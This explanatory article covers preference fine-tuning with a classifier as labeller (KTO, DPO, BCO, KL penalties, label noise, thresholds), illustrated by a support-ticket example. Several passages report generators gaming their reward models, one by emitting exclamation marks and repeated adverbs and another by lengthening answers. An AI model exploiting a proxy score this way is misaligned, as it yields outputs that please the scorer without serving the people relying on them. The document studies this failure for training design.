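# Using a trained classifier to label outputs for preference fine-tuning, and what happens when a model is optimised against its labeller

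## Letting a classifier stand in for human annotators

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into something people can use. One part of post-training, preference fine-tuning, uses judgements of whole outputs, either comparing two replies or labelling each one good or bad. Human annotators originally supplied all of these judgements, and they still supply some at the leading laboratories.

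A trained classifier can take the place of human annotators. A classifier is a model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no fact. Many organisations already have the data to train one because they have logged how earlier outputs turned out, such as whether a user liked a chatbot's message, whether a student answered the next question correctly, or whether a molecule tested active in the laboratory. The classifier scores untried outputs, and the developer turns the scores into training labels. The *generator* is the model that the developer fine-tunes (in reinforcement learning, the policy). The *labeller* is the classifier whose score determines whether an output counts as desirable or undesirable. The *outcome* is the recorded event that the labeller learned to predict.

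### The procedure

Take a software company whose customers write in with problems, and suppose that a language model drafts the replies. The ticket system records "problem solved" when a ticket closes and the customer does not reopen it within a week. The company wants more replies that solve problems, and proceeds like this:

1. Collect past replies with their outcomes. The company exports, say, 100,000 customer messages, the reply to each, and whether the ticket ended as solved. Human agents wrote many of these replies.
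2. Train the labeller. From a message and a reply it learns to produce a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the reply solved the problem. The company holds some tickets back to check the estimates.
3. Sample new replies. The generator writes several replies to each of a few thousand messages. No customer receives them, so they have no outcome.
4. Score the new replies with the labeller.
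5. Cut the scores at a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a reply that scores 0.81 becomes desirable and one that scores 0.34 becomes undesirable. Replies at 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label.
6. Fine-tune the generator on the labels. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) accepts single outputs marked desirable or undesirable. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs a preferred and a rejected reply to the same message, which the company can make by pairing a high scorer with a low one.
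7. If another round seems worthwhile, return to step 3 with the updated generator.

With human annotators, people would do the work of steps 4 and 5. Everything else could stay the same.

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses three evaluator scores and two cut-offs. It labels an output desirable if its lowest score is at least 7 and undesirable if its highest is at most 4, provided the three scores roughly agree. It discards the rest, leaving 3.45% of the candidates, and passes these to KTO with their labels but not their scores. Rejection sampling is simpler. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as sampling often 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt, ranking them with a trained scorer and fine-tuning on only the best. Lambert also suggests a simple check that the support company could use, which is fine-tuning a second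 copy on randomly chosen replies. If the copy trained on high-scoring replies does no better, the scores are adding nothing useful.

Determining the outcome in step 1 may itself require a model. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) includes a task built on customer calls from the company Dialpad. A model reads the transcript and picks the result of the call from 30 fixed labels, such as "issue resolved" or "transferred". A company that filled its outcome column this way would be training its labeller on outcomes that another model inferred.

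### Why developers use logged outcomes

The obvious reasons to use a classifier instead of human annotators are cost and delay. Lambert describes a smaller contract for human preference data that costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks, with a good part of the early batches likely to be discarded while buyer and vendor settle what they want. The support company already has its 100,000 outcomes and keeps collecting more. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *KTO* that yes-or-no labels in general are more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons between two outputs.

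Annotators also disagree. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that two hired labellers, asked to pick the most positive of four text continuations, chose the same one 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking. The researchers agreed with one another 62% of the time. With support replies, an annotator can also see that a reply is polite and plausible but usually can't see whether it fixed the customer's problem. The ticket record at least comes from the customer's side of the exchange.

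### Origins, and some vocabulary

The 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI is the usual starting point for this way of training language models. Earlier researchers had trained models to score outputs from human judgements, but mostly in simple simulated environments. Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a passage. They used those choices to train a *reward model*, which scores any output, and then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write continuations that scored highly. For the style tasks, 5,000 human choices were enough. The reward model scored two million continuations during training, or 400 for every human choice.

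"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes an experiment in which a classifier replaced the human annotators. The researchers trained it on Amazon product reviews to tell positive from negative, then used its score as the reward for a language model writing cheerful continuations of passages from books. This was a controlled test of their training method, and it worked, in that the scores rose. But in 77% of contexts, people preferred the continuations from a model trained on human choices for the same task. The classifier had learned to recognise positive product reviews, which is related to recognising cheerful fiction but different enough for readers to notice.

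That result shows why two kinds of score need separate names. The *proxy score* is the labeller's number for an output. The *true score* is how good the output is by the standard that matters, which in the support case is whether it would solve the customer's problem. Training uses only the proxy score. Usually nobody can compute the true score at scale, because asking a person every time would cost far too much. This is why Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the reward model as a proxy.

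To stop the generator from chasing the proxy score anywhere it leads, developers tie it to a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the generator from before this stage of training. They measure how far the two have moved apart with the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback-Leibler). For a prompt $x$, a generator $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

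To calculate the divergence, we sample outputs $y$ from the generator, divide each one's probability under the generator by its probability under the reference model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. If only two replies are possible, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the generator gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it becomes large when the generator favours outputs that the reference model would almost never produce.

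Ziegler and colleagues subtracted this quantity from the reward, so that training maximised, on average,

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the proxy score and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. For the sentiment task with human feedback they adjusted $\beta$ to hold the divergence at 10, which means that a typical output was about 22,000 times likelier under the trained model than under the original. That sounds enormous, but it is spread over a couple of dozen words. When they removed the penalty in the product-review experiment, the model produced strings of exclamation marks and repeated adverbs, which the classifier scored highly.

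### How often the labeller sees fresh outputs

Developers can connect the same labeller to the same generator in three ways. The difference lies in how often the labeller scores outputs from the generator as it currently stands. Researchers call such outputs *on-policy*, and outputs from another source or an earlier version *off-policy*. (Usage is loose. As Lambert notes, people who work on preference tuning often say "on-policy" for anything sampled from the model just before fine-tuning began. The stricter sense is the useful one here.)

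The simplest method is to label a fixed dataset once. The support company scores one batch of replies, either from the starting generator or from old files, sets the labels, and uses them for the whole of training. The labeller never scores what the generator writes after training begins, so if the generator starts making a new kind of mistake partway through, no label will reinforce it further or correct it. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) trained a model to write businesses' replies to customer reviews, using a fixed dataset of past reviews, responses and preference pairs built from them, because collecting live feedback from users was too expensive.

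When relabelling in rounds, the company samples new replies from the updated generator after each round of fine-tuning and scores them with the labeller. *CoRe* (2026), a system that rewrites search queries for a video platform, works this way. In each phase, it samples a set of rewrites, scores them with the platform's relevance model, and keeps the best and worst as pairs. It then trains on those pairs for many steps before sampling again. The scoring can be done in off-peak hours. Working in phases also let the developers switch to a newer relevance model partway through, because they only had to regenerate the current phase's data.

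Using the score directly as a reward, as in the 2019 study, is reinforcement learning proper. The generator produces a batch of replies, the labeller scores them, and training updates the generator's parameters to make higher-scoring replies more likely. The updated generator then produces the next batch. The scores are not cut off at a threshold, so a reply scored 0.99 receives a higher reward than one scored 0.51. The labeller scores new outputs at nearly every step, which can mean thousands of times in a long run.

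How much does the frequency matter? Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied it while holding the starting model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and the reward model fixed. They measured how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's answers to a baseline's, with a correction for length:

| Training | Fresh outputs scored | Win rate |
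|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 27.3% |
| DPO, fixed dataset | once, before training | 53.2% |
| DPO, in rounds | every 10 steps | 81.6% |
| DPO, continuous | every step | 83.1% |
| Score as direct reward (GRPO) | every step | 75.2% |

Most of the gain came from refreshing the outputs at all. Refreshing them at every step added little over refreshing them every ten steps, and using the score directly did no better than turning it into preference pairs. Lambert reads the wider literature as showing that reinforcement learning usually does slightly better than DPO, but one reason Lambert gives is that plain DPO trains on outputs from earlier or other models. The two accounts are consistent if training on the model's own recent outputs matters more than the choice of algorithm.

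However, Lanchantin and colleagues saw answers grow longer over training in the frequently refreshed runs, because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores and the generator exploited that. They used a length-adjusted score to choose among saved versions of the model. The generator trained continuously on chat prompts also fell from 47.4% to 35.0% on a mathematics test that did not involve the reward model. More frequent scoring therefore lets the generator learn more from the labeller, but also gives it more chances to pick up the labeller's errors. The GPT-4 judge is also a proxy, which is a reason for caution about the exact win rates.

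### Three gaps between the score and the goal

A support ticket that closes and stays closed counts as solved, but some tickets stay closed because the customer gave up. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, faced this problem when they built a support agent for a referral programme at the company T-Tech. Their headline measure was the share of conversations that closed without a human operator, but they tracked repeat contact separately, since "closure does not necessarily mean resolution". In an eight-day randomised trial, the share rose from 63.3% with the old bot to 80.8% with the new agent, while repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Both measures improved, which is decent evidence that the agent was solving more problems, although neither would detect customers who gave up for good. The agent's training reward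 was based on checking the factual claims in each reply against the company's records, not on closure. Training on closure would reward any reply that ends the conversation, including one that puts the customer off asking again.

Even if "solved" meant exactly what the company wants, the labeller would only estimate it. If replies with numbered steps usually solved the problem in the old tickets, the labeller may give numbered steps high scores even when the steps are wrong. A kind of output that the labeller systematically scores too high is a *blind spot*. The T-Tech trials contain a mild example of a sensible-looking score that failed to track the outcome. Stoianov and colleagues had an automated judge compare two versions of their agent by how well the replies matched templates drawn from human operators' answers. One version won 74.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, but with real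 customers it closed only 78.6% of conversations without an operator, against 84.4% for the other. That judge measured resemblance to operators and was never trained on closures, so its failure is little evidence of how large a proper outcome classifier's error would be.

The labeller learned from replies that people and earlier systems wrote. Fine-tuning changes what the generator writes, and the more it changes, the less the labeller's accuracy on old tickets predicts its accuracy on new replies. Ziegler and colleagues anticipated this. In some runs, they kept collecting human choices on the current model's outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times. They called this "online" data collection, which refers to refreshing the labeller's training data, not to how often the labeller scores the generator. People preferred the refreshed version's summaries of news articles and Reddit posts,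 but refreshing made no real difference on the simpler style tasks. The support company could collect such data only by sending new replies to real customers and waiting a week for each outcome.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the KL penalty, the easier defence to apply, as a way to keep the generator close to the reward model's training data. This worked well in the 2019 style experiments with human feedback because the reward model had learned from the starting model's own outputs, so staying near the reference model also meant staying near the training data. The penalty does not guarantee this when the labeller was trained on human agents' replies. The reference model may already write quite differently from the agents, in which case the labeller is scoring text unlike its training data even before fine-tuning begins.

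## How fine-tuning uses a yes-or-no label

After the support company applies a threshold to its scores, each sampled reply has one of two labels. Fine-tuning raises the probability of replies labelled desirable and lowers the probability of the others. KTO, DPO and Binary Classifier Optimization differ in how much they change the model in response to each example, which matters when some labels are wrong.

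### The KTO loss

KTO takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues carried this idea over to text. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, they define an implied reward

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the generator and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. (This $r$ comes from the two language models alone. It is not the labeller's score, for which the earlier reward formula used the same letter.) It is zero when both models give the output the same probability, and positive when fine-tuning has made the output more likely. The value of an example is then

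$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

and training minimises

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right].$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ depending on the label. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, $z_0$ is 4, both weights are 1, and a reply has $r = 12$. If the label is desirable, the value is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$ and the loss is 0.31. If the label is undesirable, the loss is 0.69. The labeller's score affects the loss only by determining which of the formula's two lines applies.

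**The reference point.** In theory $z_0$ is the KL divergence between generator and reference model, which is the average $r$ of the generator's own outputs. Estimating it properly would mean sampling from the generator at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead take a small batch of $m$ examples, match each prompt with the output that belongs to the next prompt, and average:

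$$\hat{z}_0 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right),$$

with the last prompt taking the first output. In the support company's data, a reply about a refund might end up under a question about a password. They use mismatched outputs because the matching ones were often picked for being especially good or bad, so their rewards are unusually large. The estimate is biased but cheap. It also depends on the batch, and Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, recommends at least four examples per step.

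The reference point $z_0$ discourages crude changes, such as opening every reply with the same apology. If the generator learned to do this, $r$ would rise for the desirable replies that contain the apology, but $z_0$ would tend to rise too, because the apology would become more likely under any prompt. To improve, the generator has to make desirable replies more likely relative to everything else it might write.

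**The curve and $\beta$.** Kahneman and Tversky's value function was a power curve, which made training numerically unstable. Like that curve, the logistic function flattens far from the reference point in both directions, which is the feature that matters here. A larger $\beta$ makes it flatten sooner. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest 0.1 as a default, smaller values for a model already fine-tuned on the same data, and values up to 0.5 when the reference model is very good.

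**The two weights.** If $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, they recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}.$$

If the labeller marks 3,000 of the company's replies as desirable and 1,000 as undesirable, and $\lambda_D$ is 1, then $\lambda_U$ should lie between 2 and 3. Hugging Face gives a slightly narrower range, limiting the ratio of total desirable weight to total undesirable weight to at most 4/3. Neither range is a strict rule. For tasks such as avoiding toxic text, where a bad output does more harm than a good one does good, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving the undesirable examples more total weight. The weights also amplify labelling mistakes. If desirable labels are rare and carry a weight of 10, one reply wrongly labelled desirable can affect training as much as ten correctly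 labelled undesirable replies with a weight of 1.

### How hard each label pushes

The gradient shows what a single label does. Write $s = \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$. For a desirable output, a step of training changes the generator's parameters in proportion to

$$\lambda_D\, \beta\, s(1-s)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

which makes the output more likely. For an undesirable output the sign flips and $\lambda_U$ replaces $\lambda_D$. The factor $s(1-s)$ therefore sets how much the label counts.

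With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 0$, $s$ is 0.5 at $r = 0$ and the factor is 0.25, its maximum. At $r = -50$, $s$ is about 0.0067 and the factor is about 0.007, so the label has less than a thirtieth of the effect it has at $r = 0$. For a reply of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), an $r$ of −50 means that the generator makes each token only about 22% less likely, on average, than the reference model does.

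A reply labelled desirable would reach −50 mostly through the effect of other labels. If the labeller has marked hundreds of rude replies undesirable, training makes rudeness less likely in general. A rude reply mislabelled as desirable then sits far below the reference point, and KTO gives it almost no weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer this as one reason why KTO copes well with noisy feedback. They also point out the drawback that KTO may ignore a correct label that is merely hard to learn.

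This protection is missing at the start. Before the first step, the generator and the reference model are identical, so every reply has $r = 0$ and every label, right or wrong, has the full factor of 0.25. The method described here samples its replies from this same model. Later rounds may not restore the protection. If the company samples again from the updated generator and keeps the original reference model, the average $r$ of the new replies equals the KL divergence, which $z_0$ is meant to estimate. Their $r$ therefore tends to be near $z_0$, where labels have the most effect.

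The factor is also symmetric, which can hurt the company. Suppose the labeller marks nearly all replies with confident but wrong instructions as desirable, and training has raised such replies to $r = 50$. If the labeller then correctly marks one as undesirable, that label gets a factor of only 0.007, because KTO discounts labels that disagree with most of the earlier ones.

### What the experiments on KTO found

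Ethayarajh and colleagues published their main results in 2024. Most of their data consisted of preference pairs, which they split, calling the preferred output desirable and the other undesirable. In the most quoted experiment they started from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that had been through ordinary fine-tuning but no preference training. They trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback, a public dataset of model-written replies with ratings from GPT-4. They then measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks:

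| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO on pairs | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, both outputs of each pair | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one output per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without $z_0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with $\log \sigma$ in place of $\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to a company with single labelled replies, because there KTO was trained on at most one reply from each pair. Not every score improved, and on TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, KTO scored 31.2, below both DPO (36.5) and the starting model (36.3).

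A second experiment trained Llama-7B after up to 90% of the desirable examples had been discarded, leaving one for every ten undesirable examples. To compensate, $\lambda_D$ was raised to 13.33. GPT-4, acting as judge, still preferred the KTO model's answers at least as often as a DPO model's. Human judges agreed on the general ranking in a separate comparison using Mistral-7B, preferring KTO's answers to the dataset's own 72.9% of the time, against 62.1% for DPO, over 214 comparisons each.

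KTO has done less well in later comparisons. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports results for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to general requests. With a correction for length, KTO scores below DPO on all four models, by between 2.3 points (24.5% against 26.8%) and 8.7 points (61.7% against 70.4%). On Arena-Hard, a similar test, it scores below DPO on three of the four.

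The results probably disagree partly because of what was measured, since KTO's largest wins came on mathematics and reasoning. Tuning also matters. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO's best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's, and they advise starting at $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Hugging Face advises against going above $10^{-6}$ for most models at the default $\beta$. When recommended settings differ by a factor of five, a gap of a few points is weak evidence that one method is better. It is safer to conclude that KTO is competitive with DPO and can use data that DPO cannot. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for data that arrives as yes-or-no labels, and expect DPO to do better when clean pairs are available. Their labels came from people or from a general-purpose language model, so the experiments don't show how KTO behaves when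 an outcome classifier supplies the labels.

### Pairs built from scores

If the company instead trains on pairs, each made of a high scorer $y_w$ and a low scorer $y_l$ for the same message, DPO minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, r(x,y_w) - \beta\, r(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

DPO uses only the difference between the two rewards, so it has no $z_0$. It also has no threshold, which changes what the generator can learn from the same scores. Suppose that two replies to a difficult billing dispute score 0.22 and 0.41, while two replies to a simple password question score 0.78 and 0.93. With a threshold of 0.5, KTO receives two undesirable replies and two desirable ones. These labels mostly reflect which problem was hard, and they don't distinguish the better reply to either customer. DPO receives one comparison for each customer, in which the higher-scoring reply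 is preferred.

Pairing also cancels one type of labeller error. If the classifier scores every reply to a short message 0.2 too high, the order within each pair stays the same, whereas with a yes-or-no threshold the same error could push both replies over it. Errors that depend on the reply do not cancel. A labeller that overrates numbered steps will favour the numbered reply in any pair with only one, and picking the highest-scoring of many samples makes such a reply more likely to be chosen.

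However, DPO discards the information that both replies are bad, so it will raise the 0.41 reply relative to the 0.22 reply even if neither would solve the problem. It also treats a gap of 0.01 like a gap of 0.7 unless the company sets a minimum gap. Its gradient does not fade for labels that contradict what the generator has learned. The factor corresponding to $s(1-s)$ is $\sigma(\beta r(x,y_l) - \beta r(x,y_w))$, which starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1 as the generator moves towards the reply labelled worse. As Cho and colleagues note, such a pair may be a valuable hard example or a labelling error, and the loss weights it heavily in both cases.

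Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving more weight to examples with extreme scores, which would keep some of the information in the scores while still training on single replies. They describe this as the simplest way to use ratings with KTO but do not test it.

### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, reach single labels by a different route. Their method, BCO, treats the generator itself as a classifier. The quantity $\beta r$ serves as its logit, the number that a logistic function turns into a probability, and training pushes that probability towards 1 for desirable outputs and 0 for undesirable ones:

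$$L_{\text{BCO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{desirable}}\left[\log \sigma(\beta r - \delta)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{undesirable}}\left[\log \sigma\big(-(\beta r - \delta)\big)\right].$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for classifiers, plus a shift $\delta$. (There are now two classifiers. The labeller produced the labels, and the generator learns to reproduce them through its own probabilities.)

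The justification is a short piece of algebra. For any numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b} > 1 + e^{-(a+b)}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $-\log\sigma(a+b) < -\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(b)$. If $a$ is $\beta r$ for a preferred output and $b$ is $-\beta r$ for a rejected one, the left side is the DPO loss and the right side is the classifier loss without the shift. This classifier loss is therefore an upper bound on the DPO loss, so lowering it limits how large the DPO loss can be, even though training doesn't need pairs.

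The classifier loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, but it can be far too high without the shift $\delta$. Suppose both outputs have become more likely, with $\beta r$ at 5 for the preferred one and 3 for the other. The DPO loss is only 0.13, because the preferred output leads by 2. The unshifted classifier loss is 3.06, nearly all of it because $\beta r$ for the undesirable output is still above zero. Setting $\delta = 4$, halfway between the two values, reduces the classifier loss to 0.63. In practice, $\delta$ is set to the midpoint between the average rewards of the two classes and smoothed over time.

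BCO also corrects for some prompts being easier than others. Jung and colleagues imagine a chatbot that is good at writing and bad at coding, so that most approvals come from writing requests and most complaints from coding requests. They train a small model to predict the odds of a positive label from the prompt alone, and weight each undesirable example by those odds. Failures on easy prompts then count for more than failures on hard ones. If 80% of replies to password questions are desirable, an undesirable reply to such a question gets a weight of 4. If only 20% of replies to billing disputes are desirable, an undesirable one gets a weight of 0.25.

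The main practical difference from KTO lies in the gradient. For a reply labelled desirable, with $\beta = 0.1$ and both reference points at zero, the factors are:

| $r$ | KTO | BCO |
|---|---|---|
| +50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| +20 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| −20 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| −50 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

KTO and BCO both stop adjusting the generator on an example once its output probabilities strongly match the label. When they strongly contradict the label, KTO also stops, while BCO makes larger adjustments. A generator trained with BCO should therefore learn more from correct labels on difficult cases, but occasional labelling mistakes should also do more damage.

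Experiments have not settled which matters more. On Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human choices between assistant replies, Jung and colleagues found that KTO improved win rate only about half as much as DPO did. The classifier loss did much better with the shift than without it, and with the shift it beat DPO in some combinations of model and dataset. Yet in the Zephyr experiment above, replacing $\sigma$ with $\log \sigma$, the same shape that BCO uses, lowered KTO's GSM8K score by 11 points. That variant lacked BCO's shift, so the two results are compatible. The published version of *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that BCO performs on par with DPO on paired data and also works with five-point ratings of answers to real users' queries. Hugging Face's library also includes BCO, though its *BCO Trainer* lists it under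 "experimental".

### Stray errors and consistent ones

How much damage wrong labels do depends on how they are distributed. Suppose the labeller is wrong 20% of the time, independently of what the reply contains. For a type of reply that deserves the desirable label, 80% of labels push the reply's probability up and 20% push it down. With equal weights and the same $r$, the average push is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ of what perfect labels would give, so training is slower but still goes in the right direction.

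Now suppose the labeller is always right about three-quarters of replies and wrong 80% of the time about the remaining quarter, say those with numbered steps. Its overall error rate is still 20%. But for numbered replies the average push is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, so training steadily moves the model in the wrong direction. More data doesn't help, because the labeller makes the same error on the new replies.

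Cho and colleagues ran a test close to this comparison. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on Anthropic-HH after deliberately reversing some of the preference labels. In one condition they reversed pairs at random. In the other they chose pairs by the length of the replies, so that the faulty labels taught that shorter is better. They then measured how often the trained model's implied rewards ranked a test pair correctly, where guessing would give 50%:

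| Method | No flips | 20% random | 20% by length | 40% random | 40% by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 57.0 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 49.2 | 58.8 | 44.9 |
| GAPO | 66.8 | 64.9 | 58.3 | 59.8 | 52.0 |

DPO lost less than half a point when a fifth of the labels were reversed at random, but nine points when the same number were reversed by length. Dr. DPO, a variant built to withstand noisy labels, did worst and scored below random guessing. GAPO, the method Cho and colleagues propose, gives less weight to pairs whose ranking weakens when the model's parameters change slightly. It did better with 20% of the labels reversed but still lost more than eight points.

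KTO was not part of this test, but there is little reason to expect its fading gradient to protect it from consistently wrong labels. The gradient fades for labels that contradict the others, and consistently wrong labels agree with one another. In a related result, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when a prompt has two possible outputs and contradictory feedback, a KTO update with equal weights makes the output that the majority prefers relatively more likely. This helps if most of the labels are right. But a trained classifier gives an identical output the same label every time, and usually gives similar outputs similar labels, so most labels within a blind spot are wrong. Further rounds of training can make the problem worse, because the generator produces more of the outputs that the labeller overrates.

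Consistent errors can be corrected if their form is known. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, adapt a model to one person's writing by treating that person's past texts as desirable and other people's as undesirable. Many of the undesirable labels are wrong because other people also write competent headlines and abstracts, and training against their texts penalises competent writing. Ma and colleagues estimate the overlap between the two sets as a fraction $\alpha$. They compute the loss for treating the other people's texts as undesirable, subtract $\alpha$ times the loss for treating the target person's texts the same way, and rescale the result. They report that this consistently beat the other methods they tried, which included KTO and BCO. The support company could do something similar if it knew that, say, 30% of its "undesirable" replies were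 good ones that resembled its other good replies, but it couldn't make that estimate for a blind spot nobody had noticed.

### An automatic safety auditor as labeller

*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained classifier as the labeller in image generation. The system monitors a text-to-image model as it generates an image. When the classifier, called the auditor, detects nudity or violence, a second model, the inpainter, repaints that region. The auditor also supplies the safe and unsafe labels for fine-tuning the inpainter, with no further human annotation.

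The auditor was trained on labels from InternVL-3.5, a model that takes images and text. InternVL sorted 82,000 images into safe, nudity and violence, and Dhoot and colleagues left out images whose scores were close to the threshold. The auditor was 88% accurate on held-out images, but it found only 78% of those in the nudity class. Dhoot and colleagues expect the remaining errors in InternVL's labels to be mostly systematic, with InternVL sometimes labelling harmless pictures that show a lot of skin, such as bikini photographs, as nudity. They decided against asking InternVL several times and taking the majority answer, because repetition cannot remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

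They ruled out DPO because it would have needed a preferred and a rejected image for every prompt. They first chose KTO because it treats gains and losses separately, which seemed to suit a task where letting an unsafe image through is far worse than repainting a harmless one. In early runs, the inpainter had not learned to separate safe from unsafe images after 500 steps, and one version filled the masked region with blue. They blame the failure to separate the images largely on the random noise used in training image models, which changed the measured reward about ten times as much as the difference between safe and unsafe images did. They then switched to BCO, and the final model learned to paint clothing over nudity.

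This is weak evidence that BCO is the better loss. When they moved to BCO, they also changed how they measured the reward, where they placed the reference point and how they penalised unwanted changes to the image. Early BCO runs had also failed, smearing the region instead of repainting it. The class weights stayed the same (1 for safe, 5 for nudity, 12 for violence), so BCO did not gain its advantage by punishing unsafe images more. Part of their explanation is also backwards. They credit BCO with continuing to push on examples the model already classifies correctly and confidently, but its gradient fades on those and persists on examples the model gets wrong. When an auditor supplies the labels, some of the examples that the model seems to get wrong will be ones the auditor mislabelled.

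## The choice of a decision threshold, and what 0.5 means

A threshold of 0.5 minimises the harm from wrong labels only if the labeller's scores are accurate probabilities and wrongly accepting a reply does as much harm as wrongly rejecting one. Even then, 0.5 can be a poor choice for fine-tuning, because it selects every reply that will probably succeed, and on an easy question that may be all of them.

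### Where to cut if the scores are right

A classifier has good *calibration* if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 70% of the replies it scores at 0.7 do solve the problem. Take a calibrated labeller and a reply with score $p$. If the company labels this reply desirable, it is wrong with probability $1-p$, and if it labels the reply undesirable, it is wrong with probability $p$. Write $C_D$ for the cost of a false "desirable" and $C_U$ for the cost of a false "undesirable". The desirable label has the lower expected cost when $(1-p)\,C_D < p\,C_U$, which rearranges to

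$$p > t = \frac{C_D}{C_D + C_U}.$$

When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, $t = 0.5$. Counting every mistake as one is the usual default in classification theory, and Diochnos (2026) calls it 0–1 loss in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. If a false "desirable" is four times as bad as a false "undesirable", $t$ rises to 0.8. A reply that scores 0.7 then gets the undesirable label even though it would probably have worked, because calling it desirable has an expected loss of $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$, while calling it undesirable has an expected loss of only 0.7.

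Nobody knows exactly how much each kind of error harms training. The company might judge that reinforcing confident but wrong instructions does more harm than discouraging one good reply among many, which is a reason to set the threshold above 0.5. Where good replies are scarce, losing one matters more, and the threshold should be lower.

Education gives a clearer example of how much the best threshold can vary. Teaching software often moves a student on once a classifier's estimate that the student has mastered a skill passes a threshold. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) compares 30 sets of priorities for weighing extra practice against moving students on too early. The best threshold ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 for neural networks and from 0.50 to 0.89 for an older statistical model. It fell when limiting practice mattered more, as the cost rule predicts.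 But in half of the settings, the two kinds of model needed thresholds more than 0.10 apart for the same priorities. The simple cost rule would give two calibrated models the same threshold, so at least some of that gap probably comes from miscalibrated scores.

### What a score of 0.5 stands for

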